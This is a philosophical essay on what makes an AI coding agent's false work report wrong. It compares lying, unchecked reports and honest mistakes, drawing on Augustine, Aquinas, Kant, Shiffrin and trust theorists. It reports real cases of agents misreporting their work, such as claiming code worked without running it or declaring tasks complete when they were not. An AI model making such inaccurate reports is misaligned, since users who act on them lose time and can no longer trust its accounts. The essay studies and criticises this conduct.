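# What is wrong with a false AI report: the speaker's mind or the listener's trust

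## Four false reports and two explanations of what is wrong with them

A coding agent is an AI system that works on a programming task by editing files and running commands on its own, then tells its user what it did. Many users never look at the individual steps, so they decide what to do next from that final message. This makes the message a report, meaning a statement about the agent's work or the state of things that the agent offers for someone to act on. Some reports are false, and philosophers who write about lying, trust and negligence disagree about what is wrong with such statements. Some focus on the speaker, who said something he did not believe, and others on the listener, who trusted the speaker and ended up worse off.

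One small case is enough to distinguish the two explanations. A user asks a coding agent to migrate a database, which means moving its contents into a new structure without breaking the programs that depend on it. The agent reports, "The migration works." It does not work, and the user loses a day because she builds on it. The agent might have come to send that sentence in at least four ways.

1. The agent ran the tests and saw them fail. It reported success anyway.
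2. The agent could have run the tests and chose not to. It has no view about whether the migration works.
3. The agent could have run the tests and chose not to. It assumes that the work is probably fine.
4. The agent ran the tests, and a fault that nobody could reasonably have detected made them pass.

Version 1 is a lie. Version 4 is an honest mistake: a false report by a speaker who checked with reasonable care and believed the result. Versions 2 and 3 are both unchecked reports, which means false reports by a speaker who could have checked, chose not to, and does not believe the report false. The sentence "The migration works" contains no claim about testing, and an agent that added "I ran the tests" in version 2 or 3 would be telling an ordinary lie about the checking. (Whether software can see, choose or assume anything is contestable. For the moment a reader can put a human contractor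 in the agent's place and lose nothing.)

The case is invented, but real agents often make similar reports. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 per cent of the 435 work reports it examined. In one conversation from the study, a user complained of missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that the change "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program look for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent looked again only when challenged, and found that its code threw away every database command because each one began with a comment. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, contains a plainer example of an unchecked report. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, reported that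 its finished program produced the required output on both development cases, although it had never run the version it delivered.

Other real cases fall between the four versions. In a migration task that Yang and colleagues describe, the agent had to make sure that new, rebuilt and recovered tables all had the same indexes. Two tests passed, and the agent announced "All tasks complete." But the code stopped early whenever a table already had a certain kind of key, so it would never restore missing indexes on such a table. Reading the source later was enough to find this. The agent had run some checks but had not tested the condition that mattered, and whether its false report counts as an honest mistake depends on how much checking reasonable care requires.

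The lost day was a worse result than usual. In the disputed cases that Yang and colleagues traced, sorting out the problem took about four more messages from the user and about 13 minutes of recorded agent time on average. Those figures leave out the user's time between messages. They also cover only claims that a user caught and the agent then admitted were false, so they don't show how much harm a false report does when nobody notices it for a month.

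### Assertions and lies

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* opens by defining an assertion as a claim that something is the case. A guess or a conjecture also presents something as true, but more weakly, and the difference matters because an agent can always hedge. "It should work, but I have not run the tests" tells the user that the work is untested. Some hedges give little warning, though. One agent in the conversations that Yang and colleagues studied tested a plugin against a mock-up of the real program, then told the user that it "should start normally" and assured the user that it would not hang. The user tried it at once and it hung. "The migration works" has no hedge, so it is an assertion in all four versions.

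The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the standard definition, on which a person lies by making a statement they believe to be false to someone else, intending that person to believe it is true. The statement need not be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, thinking that the man is elsewhere. The comrade turns out to be in the cemetery, but on this definition the prisoner has still lied. Nor does the listener have to believe the statement. Whether someone has lied depends on the speaker's beliefs and intentions, not on what happens to the listener.

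This makes version 1 a lie but not version 4. Version 2 is harder to classify. The encyclopedia first quotes a popular wording on which a lie is a statement "made by one who does not believe it". An agent with no view about the migration does not believe that it works, so it meets this condition. The stricter restatement requires the speaker to believe the statement false, which this agent does not. Some philosophers define lying more broadly. Thomas Carson argues that it is enough if the speaker does not believe the statement true, or thinks it probably false, and Seana Shiffrin holds that people who assert something without qualification while agnostic about it are lying. On either view, version 2 is a lie.

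Version 3 is harder to classify as a lie. An agent that assumes the migration is probably fine is not agnostic, and it does not think failure is more likely. To call its report a lie, one would have to show that thinking the migration is probably fine falls short of believing that it works. Perhaps it does, since someone who thinks a train will probably be on time may still decline to say flatly that it will be. But then many everyday assertions would also be lies, which is a serious drawback of the definition.

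One reason to keep the narrow definition of "lie" and call versions 2 and 3 unchecked reports is that a wider definition would settle only what the word covers. The user would still not know whether a careless lie wrongs her in the same way as a lie from an agent that watched the tests fail.

### Wronging, harming and being to blame

To wrong a person, in the sense used here, is to violate a claim that this particular person holds, so that the complaint belongs to her and not just to anybody who disapproves. Lewinsohn's *'I Didn't Know It Was You'*, a paper on who counts as the victim of a wrongful act, says that someone wrongs X by violating an obligation to X. The victim then has a special position when it comes to apology, forgiveness, repair and perhaps resentment. A bystander can think the agent's conduct disgraceful, but he cannot forgive it on the user's behalf.

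Harm is a setback to how things go for a person, such as the lost day, and harm and wronging can each occur without the other. Lewinsohn's main example of harm without wronging, at least as the court saw it, is the American negligence case *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Company* (1928). A railway guard pushed a passenger to help him onto a moving train and knocked a package of fireworks out of his hands. The explosion injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing far away on the platform. Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority, found for the railway. He reasoned that the guard may have been careless towards the passenger but had breached no duty to Mrs Palsgraf, because he could not have foreseen any danger to her. She had to show "a 'wrong' to herself", and an injury was not enough for that.

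Wronging without harm is the more useful half of the distinction for false reports. Suppose the agent in version 1 lies, and the user, out of habit, runs the tests herself before doing anything else. She loses almost nothing, but most people would still say she has a complaint. Kurki (2018) offers an explanation in *Rights, Harming and Wronging*. He builds his theory of rights around a test from the legal philosopher Matthew Kramer, on which a person holds a right against someone only if a breach of the duty would *typically* be bad for the right-holder. A false report about finished work is typically bad for the person who acts on it, so the test leaves room for a right that an agent violates even when no damage follows.

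Blame is a third matter. Someone who takes your umbrella from a stand, reasonably thinking it is his own, owes you the umbrella and probably an apology, but hardly anyone would blame him much. Blame can also exceed the wrong done to anyone. Suppose two agents skip the same tests with the same indifference and each reports that its migration worked, but only the first one's did. It is hard to see why either agent would be worse than the other, but only the second agent's user received a false report, and arguably only she has something to complain of. How much an agent is to blame depends on what it knew, what it could have done and how little it cared, while how badly it wronged the user depends on what she could claim from it and did not get.

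### Two explanations

People disagreed about what makes a lie wrong long before software existed. MacIntyre's *Truthfulness, Lies, and Moral Philosophers* (1994) traces two moral traditions that have argued for centuries without addressing each other's arguments. One runs from Aristotle through Augustine and Aquinas to Kant and forbids every lie. Aquinas held that intentionally asserting something false is wrong even if the speaker doesn't intend to deceive anybody. The other tradition runs from Plato through some of the Greek Church Fathers to John Stuart Mill and permits some lies, such as those that protect the innocent from persecutors. Its members say lying is wrong because it damages relationships that depend on people being able to believe one another. MacIntyre concludes that there are "two distinct grounds" for caring about lies, as offences against truth and as offences against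 credibility and trust.

The two families of explanation for false reports divide in roughly the same way. On a speaker-centred account, a false report is wrong because of what the speaker believed, intended or cared about. On a listener-centred account, it is wrong because it betrays the listener's trust (which is more than the reliance she places in a clock) or harms her when she acts on it. The match with MacIntyre's pair is loose. He groups the speaker's motives with the effects of the lie, and the harm he describes is to the social fabric, which does not by itself give a particular user a complaint.

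The Kantian explanation has even less to do with the user. As MacIntyre presents it, a liar offends "primarily not against those particular others" who hear the lie but against human rationality, including the liar's own. If that were the full explanation, the user who lost a day would have no better standing to complain than the rest of rational humanity. Such an explanation may be right about why lying is wrong without identifying the person who was wronged.

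It may also be a mistake to expect a single explanation. Falbo (2017), in *Analyzing the Wrongfulness of Lying*, argues that theories of lying have failed because each supposes that all lies are wrong for the same reason, when lies are objectionable in diverse ways. Version 1 fits this view well enough. The agent said what it believed was false and let down someone who trusted it, so there seems no need to choose between the two explanations. The choice starts to matter with unchecked reports, where the agent did not believe the report was false but the user was just as badly off.

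### Grounds and triggers

In all four versions the user reads the same sentence, believes it for the same reasons and loses a day. If only these facts mattered, the agent that ran the tests and was misled by an undetectable fault would wrong her as badly as the agent that lied, which few people would accept. A listener-centred account therefore needs something more, and separating the ground of a wrong from its trigger helps to show what.

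The ground is the reason why the act is wrong, and with it the answer to who may complain. The trigger is the fact, about the speaker or about the world, that brings the wrong about on a given occasion. Cardozo's rule in *Palsgraf* shows how far apart the two can be. In Lewinsohn's reconstruction, a person who believes, or should believe, that an act creates an unreasonable risk for whoever is in a certain place has a duty of care to everyone who turns out to be there. Suppose that the evidence available to him puts Hector in the building tomorrow and Bertha across town, and that the evidence is misleading and Bertha is the one inside. He has wronged Bertha, of whom he never thought, and he has not wronged Hector. The complaint is hers, but what triggers it is a fact about what he believed or should have believed. (Lewinsohn himself doubts that the victim's interests or rights explain why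 the complaint is hers, so the rule is a better illustration of a trigger than of a ground.)

For false reports there are four candidate triggers worth keeping in view, and each of them picks out a different set of versions.

| What triggers the wrong | Version 1: saw the tests fail | Version 2: no check, no view | Version 3: no check, assumes it is fine | Version 4: faulty tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
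| The speaker believes the report false | yes | no | no | no |
| The speaker does not believe the report true | yes | yes | disputed | no |
| The speaker lacks the support that reasonable care would require | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The report is false | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The table doesn't settle why a false report is wrong. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, whose definition of lying the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, call a lie "essentially a breach of faith" with the person who hears it. Yet the breach happens only if the speaker believes that the assertion is false or not true. This definition therefore explains the wrong by the listener's trust but makes it depend on the speaker's belief, so an agent that never formed a view has not lied. The opposite combination also exists. MacIntyre reviews the idea of a rule of language on which one may assert something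 only if it is true. The rule protects truth rather than any particular listener, but a speaker breaks it whenever the assertion is false, however carefully he checked.

So a philosopher may locate the wrong of lying in betrayed trust and still think that only a speaker who disbelieves what he says can betray it. He would then reach the same verdict on the case of the user with the broken migration as someone who locates the wrong in the speaker's mind. It would help her to have an argument that failing to check is itself enough to betray trust.

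Does the agent wrong the user in versions 2 and 3, and does it wrong her as much as in version 1? The sentence, the falsehood and the lost day are the same in every version, so a difference in harm cannot settle the question. Wronging her "as much" means giving her an equally strong complaint, but one part of a complaint can be stronger while another stays the same. She might have an equal claim in all three versions to have the day made good, but more to resent when the agent watched the tests fail.

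How blameworthy the agent is and how dishonest it is are separate questions. The agent in version 2 pretends to have a view it does not have, while the agent in version 3 may be sincere but lazy. If the size of a user's complaint depended only on the agent's dishonesty, the two users would not have equal complaints. Anyone who thinks their complaints are equal has to base them on something else, and the obvious candidate is that neither agent checked.

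## Accounts that find the wrong in the speaker's mind

Speaker-centred accounts of lying began largely as teaching about sin, which a theologian can largely judge without asking how it harmed others. Augustine's *On Lying*, from about 395, contains one of the simplest versions. A person lies, he wrote, who "has one thing in his mind and utters another in words", or by any other sign. Such a person has a double heart, because he keeps back a thought he believes is true and puts forward one he believes is false. Augustine judged speakers by what was in their minds and not by whether their words matched the facts, so on his account a man who repeats a falsehood he believes does not lie.

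If any agent has a double heart, the agent in version 1 does, because it saw the tests fail and reported success. The agent in version 2 is harder to classify. Augustine's liar hides something he knows or thinks about the matter in question, but this agent skipped the tests and has no view about the migration to hide. It could be said to hide its ignorance, but its ignorance is not a thought about the migration.

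Augustine is more helpful on version 3, in which the agent skipped the tests and assumes the work is probably fine. He held that someone who believes what he ought not to believe, or thinks he knows what he does not know, isn't lying when he says so, but is not "without fault" either. The fault, which Augustine called rashness, is treating something unknown as known, and it remains a fault even if the belief turns out to be true. His rule for avoiding both lying and rashness was to say only what one knows to be true or what is right to believe. An agent that followed this rule would seldom send an unchecked report. So for Augustine too, carelessness about the truth is a fault in the speaker's mind, though a different one from lying.

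### Aquinas, Kant and Shiffrin

A typical liar says something false, intends to say something false, and intends to deceive. Thomas Aquinas, in *Lying*, a question of his thirteenth-century *Summa Theologiae*, called these material falsity, formal falsity and falsity in the effect, and he defined lying by the second alone. Someone who states a falsehood he believes produces only material falsity, because he does not intend to say anything false. For Aquinas, the intention to deceive completes a lie but is not part of what makes it one. He compared a lie without that intention to a heavy object that is held up and so does not fall, but is still heavy.

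He thought lying was wrong because words are by nature signs of what a person understands, so it is unnatural for someone to "signify by his words what he does not have in his mind". This reason covers more cases than the definition does. The agent in version 2 is not a liar by the definition, because it doesn't care whether its report is true and so doesn't intend to say something false. But it does use words to signify a judgement it does not have in mind, that the migration works. Anyone who accepts the reason has to find version 2 bad in the same way as a lie, even if "lie" is the wrong word for it.

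For Aquinas, harm to the listener mainly makes some lies worse than others. A lie meant to injure is worse than one told as a joke or to help somebody, and a false opinion about something that bears on a person's good is worse than one about something that doesn't concern him. But a lie would be a sin even if it harmed no one, because it is "disordered in its own right", so he would not allow a lie even to rescue someone from danger, though he did allow prudent concealment of the truth.

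Kant went further. In the *Doctrine of Virtue* (1797; translation reproduced by the quotation site WIST, 2014), he wrote that a man who "does not believe what he tells another" has less worth than a mere thing, since a thing is at least useful. Bacin's *The Perfect Duty to Oneself Merely as a Moral Being* (2013) explains why Kant classed lying as a violation of a duty to oneself. If harm to others defined the vice, Kant argued, lying would violate only a duty to others. But people can properly blame a liar whose lie does no damage or even helps the listener. Any damage is therefore a separate wrong, against the other person's freedom or the duty of benevolence. Damage to the liar's own reputation doesn't explain the vice either, because Kant thought it showed only a lack of prudence. He located the vice in the insincerity itself, by which the liar dishonours himself.

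In Bacin's reading, the central case is what Kant called the inner lie, which makes a person contemptible in his own eyes whatever others think of him. One of Kant's examples is a man who brings himself to believe in a future judge of the world because the belief might prove useful. He has faked a conviction before his own conscience, even if there is such a judge. In version 3, if the agent assumes the migration is fine because it would rather not find out, it has talked itself into a convenient opinion. Its words match what it now thinks, but it formed that opinion insincerely. If it instead expects the migration to work because the last fifty of this kind did, it may be careless, but it has faked nothing, and it is hard to see an inner lie there.

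Kant's better-known essay on the supposed right to lie has a different basis, and Bacin warns against confusing the two. The essay concerns a duty of right, the kind that belongs to law, and leaves out the duty to oneself. Kant writes that a lie "always harms another, even if not another individual, nevertheless humanity generally", because it makes the source of right unusable. He was answering Benjamin Constant, a French philosopher who thought one might lie to a murderer to protect the man he was hunting. In the text printed in *Kant's Critique of Practical Reason and Other Works*, Kant accuses Constant of confusing harming someone with wronging him. Kant argues that if a truthful answer leads to harm for the hunted man, the harm is an accident, and the man had no right to demand a lie for his benefit.

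Seana Shiffrin's *Speech Matters* (2014) keeps Kant's interest in what speech is for but drops much of the rest of his account. Barber's *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty* (2019) places her in a long line of writers who object to lying as the abuse of a method. Montaigne thought that people are tied to one another only by their word, and the Islamic scholar Ibn al-Qayyim compared a lying tongue to a faculty that no longer works. Shiffrin starts from the claim that people can be moral agents only in cooperation with others, which requires reliable ways of learning what others think, want and have committed themselves to. Assertion is one of those ways, and a liar corrupts it by presenting a belief he does not have.

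Shiffrin holds that speech must be precise and authoritative to serve this purpose. People can easily evade a vaguely worded promise. And when they do not treat the exact words of someone in a subordinate position as authoritative, they can substitute their own interpretation. Shiffrin also separates the wrong of lying from the wrong of deceiving, though one sentence may involve both.

Barber agrees about the abuse but denies that only liars commit it. For example, a job candidate might say of a rival, "I never realised Mr H was fired for selling commercially sensitive information", knowing that he wasn't. She has not literally stated a falsehood, but Barber counts both her remark and lies as dishonesty, by which Barber means expressing what one knows to be untrue.

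### Three triggers

These accounts differ over which state of mind makes an assertion wrong, and the differences matter most for unchecked reports.

Some accounts count a false report as a lie only if the speaker believes it is false. Augustine's double thought and Aquinas's intention to state a falsehood both imply this condition, and Barber's definition is stricter because it requires the speaker to know the report is false. Only version 1 meets the belief condition. Awkwardly, an agent that wants to report success and suspects the tests would fail can avoid forming that belief by not running them. Augustine could still call the agent rash, and Kant might find an inner lie, but neither would be accusing it of lying to the user.

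A looser trigger is that the speaker does not believe the report. Aquinas's reason about signs supports this trigger, as does Shiffrin, who counts agnostic speakers as liars. Kant supports both triggers within a few lines. He begins with the man who does not believe what he tells another, then describes him as someone whose words contain "the contrary of what he thinks". A person with no opinion fits only the first description. The looser trigger covers version 2, because the agent presents a belief it does not have.

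It counts version 3 as a lie only if thinking the migration is "probably fine" falls short of believing that it worked. That makes the line between the two unchecked reports look rather arbitrary, because both agents skipped the same tests. If asked whether the migration worked, one agent would have said it had no idea and the other that it supposed so, and the user would be surprised to learn that this difference decides whether she was lied to.

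Both belief triggers also apply to speakers who seem to have done nothing wrong. In an example by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, Stella is a devout creationist who teaches biology to fourth-graders. She thinks her duty as a teacher is to present what the evidence supports, so she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, though she does not believe it. Most philosophers who discuss the case agree that she has not lied. Similarly, a user would be glad to have a contractor's report that a migration worked if it was based on thorough tests, even if the contractor kept a superstitious conviction that the migration would fail.

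In *Testimonial Worth*, Andrew Peet discusses Stella and offers a trigger that depends on character. He begins with two drunk brothers who speed through residential streets. Sam hits and kills a child, while Bam gets home safely because no child happens to run into the road. Both drove with the same motives and the same disregard for others, so in one respect they deserve the same assessment. Peet then turns to the brothers' sisters. Samantha wants her neighbour to believe that Sam has never been in a car accident, so she says he hasn't, though she has no reason to think so and doesn't much care whether it is true. Her statement is false. Bamantha says the same about Bam with the same indifference, and her statement happens to be true.

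Peet thinks that the sisters display the same testimonial worth, which is the quality of character that a speaker shows in making an assertion. It includes her commitment to truthfulness, how she responds to the norms of communication, and whether she forms her beliefs responsibly. Testimonial worth is poor when the character behind the assertion could show itself in a falsehood. Peet means the character a speaker shows on that occasion, so a usually careful person can sometimes show poor worth. Stella's worth is not poor, because her concern for the evidence makes up for her disbelief. If evolution turned out to be false, her false statement would be the result of bad luck, not of a defect in her as an informant.

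By this trigger, the agent in version 1 plainly fails and the agent in version 4 plainly passes, since Peet allows that someone with excellent reasons may still be wrong through bad luck. The agent in version 2 matches Samantha, or nearly does. Version 3 depends on why the agent did not check. If the tests would have taken a minute and it could not be bothered, a false report is what one would expect from an agent that forms beliefs so irresponsibly. If they would have taken nine hours and the agent had seen many similar migrations succeed, the falsehood might be mostly bad luck. So the trigger applies to both unchecked reports in their ordinary forms, and it gives a reason for excusing some.

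Using testimonial worth in this way goes beyond what Peet claims for it. He defines a lie as an assertion that displays poor testimonial worth and that the speaker believes to be false, so Samantha is not a liar. He says the belief condition could be replaced by a weaker one, such as thinking the statement more likely false than true, but that would not cover the agent in version 2, which has no view, or the one in version 3, which thinks success more likely. He also doubts that there is any general moral prohibition on lying. He offers a way to judge speakers, and someone who wants to say that poor testimonial worth makes a report wrong needs a further argument.

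### A lie that turns out to be true

Suppose the agent in version 1 sees the tests fail, reports "The migration works" anyway, and turns out to be right. The tests were out of date and the database is fine. The user builds on it and loses nothing.

Speaker-centred accounts can explain what is wrong when an agent reports something it believes is false and the report turns out to be true. The listener gains no false belief and loses no time, yet hardly anyone would accept that nothing is wrong. Augustine would say that the agent lied, since it presented as true what it took to be false. Aquinas says that telling a truth while intending a falsehood is *more* opposed to truthfulness than telling a falsehood while intending the truth. Barber, who requires that a lie be untrue, would call this an attempted lie. He considers it equally culpable, though, so the disagreement is mostly about the word.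 Bamantha makes a similar point about unchecked reports. An agent that skips the tests out of indifference shows the same testimonial worth whether it turns out to be right or wrong.

On all these accounts, something is wrong with the agent. It is less clear that the agent has wronged the user. Augustine says that a man who tells a truth he thinks false does not deceive his listener about the fact, but only "in so far as he is thought to know or think as he utters". Likewise, the user has a true belief about her database and a false one about her agent. The false belief may matter a good deal, because if she later reads the log and sees that the agent reported success after watching the tests fail, she'll want to go back over everything else it has told her. But she may be like an employer who discovers a fault in a worker without having been wronged by it.

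Judging the two indifferent agents equal in testimonial worth likewise seems fair, but it seems a doubtful guide to what their users can complain about. A speaker-centred account can distinguish between the users only by adding something outside the speaker's mind, such as the truth of the report or the loss that followed it.

### Who has the complaint?

Kant's and Aquinas's accounts don't easily explain why the user in version 1 seems to have a complaint that nobody else has. In the *Doctrine of Virtue*, Kant says the liar violates a duty to himself, while Aquinas says the liar misuses signs. Either could add that the lie also hurt her, but the hurt would be a separate wrong, which an honest mistake might do just as well.

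Kant accepted, in at least one case, that a lie can be wrong without wronging the person who hears it. In a passage from his lectures on ethics that Barber quotes, he considers lying to someone who has lied to him. "I do him no wrong if I lie to him in return", Kant says, but he thinks he would still violate the right of mankind.

Hazlett, in *Truthfulness without Truth*, argues against philosophers who explain why lying is bad by saying that false belief is bad. His example is Karen, a tennis player who will play embarrassingly badly unless she believes, falsely, that she and her opponent are evenly matched. A friend tells her that they are. The false belief helps her, but Hazlett thinks the lie is still bad to some extent, because the friend ought to prefer a way of giving her confidence without lying. Kant could agree with that. Hazlett also rejects the reply that false belief is bad in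 itself, because it would make a lie merely the cause of a bad state of affairs. When you lie, he says, "you do something to someone," and the act is bad because of what you do to that person. An account that explains the wrong only by the speaker's disordered will or poor character seems open to the same criticism.

Peet discusses a case from the philosopher David Owens in which someone overhears A telling something to B. The eavesdropper can take A at his word just as B does, but if the statement is false, only B has the right to hold A accountable for it. A's beliefs, motives and character are the same towards both listeners, so none of these can give B that right. Peet does not see this as a problem, because he thinks testimonial worth concerns what an act shows about someone's character, which he distinguishes from what that person owes to others.

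Augustine, too, looks beyond the speaker's mind when he asks who *sinned*, and judges by what happens to the listener. He imagines two men whom a traveller does not trust. The first wants to protect the traveller from robbers on a certain road, so he says the road is clear, expecting the traveller to disbelieve him and stay away. The second wants the traveller to be robbed, so he truthfully says there are robbers, also expecting to be disbelieved. If lying is deliberately saying something false, the first man lied, and if it is speaking with the will to deceive, the second did. Augustine leaves open which man lied, but he is sure the second sinned, because his words led a person to fall among robbers. In Augustine's view, the first man did nothing wrong and may even have done good.

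Speaker-centred writers have some basis for a reply. In an earlier article of the *Summa*, *Whether truth is a part of justice?*, Aquinas says that people could not live together unless they believed one another, and that a speaker therefore has a moral debt, though not a legal one, to show others the truth. This debt is presumably owed to the listener. But the truth that Aquinas has in mind is truth about the speaker, whose signs should match what is in him. The agent in version 3 thought that the migration was probably fine and said that it worked, so it met this debt, except that it may have overstated its confidence.

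Shiffrin's account allows a stronger answer, which can be constructed from Barber's comparison of lying to theft. Barber prefers to say that liars "abuse" the practice of communication, because a liar who is never caught may not damage it. A thief who takes a bicycle likewise abuses the social practice of ownership, in which everyone has a stake, but the bicycle's owner has the main complaint. Someone defending Shiffrin could say the same about assertion. Everyone has an interest in reliable channels of communication, but each assertion gives a particular listener access to a particular speaker's mind. If the speaker lacks the belief he presents, he has given that listener false access. This would answer the objection that Shiffrin's account, like Kant's, seems to make a lie an offence against everyone equally.

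This seems the best answer available, but it changes the account. The bicycle's owner can complain because the practice of ownership gives her a claim to the bicycle. A listener can complain in the same way only if the practice of assertion gives her a claim to something. A lie is then wrong partly because of what the speaker owes his listener, and his disbelief triggers the wrong. A defender of Shiffrin may accept that, but she would still have to explain why the claim covers only what the speaker believes. Shiffrin's concern is with learning one another's minds, and if the listener has a claim only to that, the agent in version 3 has roughly satisfied it. But a user who asked for a working database may reasonably think that the agent owed her more than an honest report of its optimistic belief.

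## Accounts that find the wrong in betrayed trust

A user who loses a day because of an agent's false report may well tell it, "But I trusted you." O'Neil (2017), in *Betraying Trust*, argues that people ordinarily use these words to make a distinct complaint, which only the person who trusted can make, and only against the person she trusted. Kant's and Aquinas's accounts do not easily explain this kind of complaint.

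### Trust and reliance

The philosopher Annette Baier drew the usual distinction between trust and reliance in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). In one of her examples, Kant's neighbours relied on him without trusting him when they used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept late one day, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down.

Baier thought that to trust people is to rely on their good will. Cogley objects that a fraudster like Bernie Madoff could rely on his victims' good will to get them to go along with his scheme without trusting them. Nickel's *Trust and Testimony* (2012) discusses a different test, which Richard Holton suggested in a 1994 article. In a class exercise, a student lets himself fall and relies on his classmates to catch him. If he trusts them, he will feel betrayed if they don't. Paul Faulkner calls this affective trust. A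 student who had only predicted that the others would catch him might feel disappointed or stupid, but he would not feel betrayed.

Users can take either attitude to an agent. One user has worked out that nine in ten of its migrations succeed and leaves time to fix the tenth, so she relies on it as she would on a weather forecast. Another takes the agent's word and would resent it if it had not bothered to check. (Whether it makes sense to resent software is a separate question.)

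Faulkner thinks that someone who trusts a speaker expects him to tell the truth *because* she is depending on him. Nickel argues that trust doesn't require this. He imagines a travel forum where hardly anyone believes what hotel owners post, and the owners know it. One user, Chung, has heard that a certain owner is honest, so he believes her when she writes that the internet is free and his stay will cost €68. He would resent her if this turned out to be false. But he can't think that she tells the truth because people rely on her, since she has every reason to think that nobody does. He simply expects her to do what an honest owner should. If Nickel is right, a user can trust an AI agent without supposing that it tells the truth because she depends on it.

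But people sometimes feel betrayed by others who owed them nothing, so O'Neil asks how trust could create an obligation. In his example, Andy leaves for a conference and relies on Sara to feed his laboratory mice, though she has neither agreed to do it nor encouraged him to expect it. If she learns of this, she may have to do something, since the mice would otherwise die, setting back his dissertation by at least two years. But a colleague who knew as much might have to as well, and Sara could meet her obligation by warning Andy in time. His trust alone therefore gives her no duty to feed the mice.

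### Telling someone something

An agent that reports on its work is in a different position from Sara, because it has encouraged the user to believe it. Hinchman (2005) argues in *Telling as Inviting to Trust* that telling someone something is more than asserting it within earshot, because it invites that person to trust the speaker. Suppose a woman tells a man who needs to know the time that it is noon, and he doesn't treat this as any reason to think so. Unless he doubts only her watch, he has slighted her by turning down her invitation. If he had just overheard her telling somebody else, he could have ignored it without slighting anyone.

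The invitation also puts a burden on the speaker. If somebody challenges the man about the time, he can ask the woman for a reason to believe it is noon. If she has none, he can complain that she misled him. Hinchman thinks only the person she told can make this complaint. An onlooker can criticise her for asserting something without a reason, but she did not mislead the onlooker.

Richard Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) gives a closely related account, often called the assurance view. On this view, a speaker who openly tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth, and this gives the listener a reason to believe it. A review of Moran's later book *The Exchange of Words* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives an example. If you see your host get up from the couch and head for the fridge, obviously after another beer, you have evidence that there is beer in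 the fridge, but he hasn't taken responsibility for your belief, as he would have by telling you. The reviewer accepts this difference but replies that a speaker's assurance is still a distinctive kind of evidence.

For the user with the broken migration, the responsibility the speaker takes on is what matters. J. L. Austin compared saying "I know" with making a promise, and in a passage that Hinchman quotes he warned that "if I say it lightly, I may be responsible for getting you into trouble". The agents in versions 2 and 3 made their reports lightly. If the user asked for a reason to believe that the migration worked, the agent in version 2 could offer none, and the agent in version 3 could say only that such migrations usually work. The agent in version 4 could show her the tests that passed. This would presumably be enough, since Hinchman says that a speaker does not need much to vindicate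 a claim in everyday contexts.

Hinchman's account thus seems to draw the line between the unchecked reports and the honest mistake in the right place. Moran's wording is more demanding, because a speaker who takes responsibility for the *truth* of a statement has something to answer for whenever it is false, including in version 4. This is less harsh than it sounds, since people often answer for things that were not their fault. For example, someone who reasonably took the wrong umbrella still has to return it.

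But Hinchman and Moran set out to explain why listeners may believe what speakers tell them. Most philosophers who used trust to explain lying identified a narrower set of wrongs.

### Lying as a breach of faith

Hugo Grotius, a Dutch jurist, gave an early listener-centred account in *The Rights of War and Peace* (1625). He held that a lie in the strict sense violates the listener's right to judge freely, which speakers tacitly agree to respect when they use a common language. Because people can lack, waive or lose this right, he thought that an untruth told to an infant, to someone who had agreed to be deceived, or to an enemy in war need not be a lie in the strict sense. Kant accepted part of this. In his lectures on ethics he allowed untruths, and denied that they were lies, when both people knew that the listener had no reason to expect the truth. But he did not excuse a lie to the murderer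 in Constant's example.

Chisholm and Feehan, who called lying a breach of faith, also based the wrong on a right. In their argument, as Lee (2010) sets it out in *Why Lying is Worse Than Trickery*, someone who asserts something to another person gives her the right to expect that he believes it, and he violates that right if he does not. Other kinds of deception do not involve such a right. An agent that leaves a doctored test log where the user will find it deceives her without giving her any such right.

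This right belongs to the user, which explains why the complaint is hers, but it concerns the agent's mind. In version 3, the agent gives her what she has a right to expect, as long as its assumption counts as a belief. In version 2, the verdict depends on the wording. Chisholm and Feehan's own definition excludes an agent with no view, but Lee's steps include it because they require only that the speaker does not believe what he says. Lee's wording fits the right better. If the user may expect the agent to believe its report, an agent with no belief fails to meet that expectation, just as an agent with the opposite belief does.

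Even so, Chisholm and Feehan's account draws the line between versions 2 and 3, as Shiffrin's does, and the line looks no less arbitrary here. Their account explains better than Shiffrin's who may complain, but it doesn't count any more reports as wrong. A listener-centred account can therefore treat unchecked reports as being as wrong as lies only if the listener has a right to more than the speaker's belief.

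Some philosophers compare lying with breaking a promise, and the wider right might come from promises. Mahon's *Contemporary Approaches to the Philosophy of Lying* describes Charles Fried's view that anyone who asserts something implicitly promises that it is true. Hazlett holds that lying is bad because false promising is bad. Sarah Stroud's *Lying as Infidelity* also groups lying with promise-breaking, as a form of unfaithfulness.

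A person can break a promise without meaning to. If "The migration works" carries a promise that it does, the agent has broken that promise in all four versions. Yet Fried counts a speaker as a liar only if he believes his assertion is false, so many speakers who break the promise Fried describes are not liars by his definition. He could explain the difference by saying that a liar makes a promise he believes is already broken, whereas the agent in version 2 makes one without checking whether it can keep it. But people complain about the second kind of promise too. A man who promises to repay a loan on Friday without looking at his bank balance has treated the lender badly, even if he half expected to have the money.

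In *Lying, Liars and Language* (1992), David Simpson says a liar has three deceptive aims, each of which serves the one before it. He wants to deceive his listener about some fact, to do so by deceiving her about what he believes, and to do that by openly presenting himself to her as sincere. This open show of sincerity invokes her trust, which is why a lie feels like a betrayal and not just a trick. Simpson says the liar appeals to the listener as a person and then uses that against her, rather than simply treating her as an obstacle to get around.

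An agent with no view about the migration can have the second and third of these aims but not the first, because it has no opinion of the facts to hide. It does pretend to be sincere, so on Simpson's account it has come close to lying. He also allows for degrees of lying, which depend on how committed speakers are to what they say and how committed they appear. In version 3, the agent half believes its report but delivers it as if it were sure, so on this view it has perhaps lied a little.

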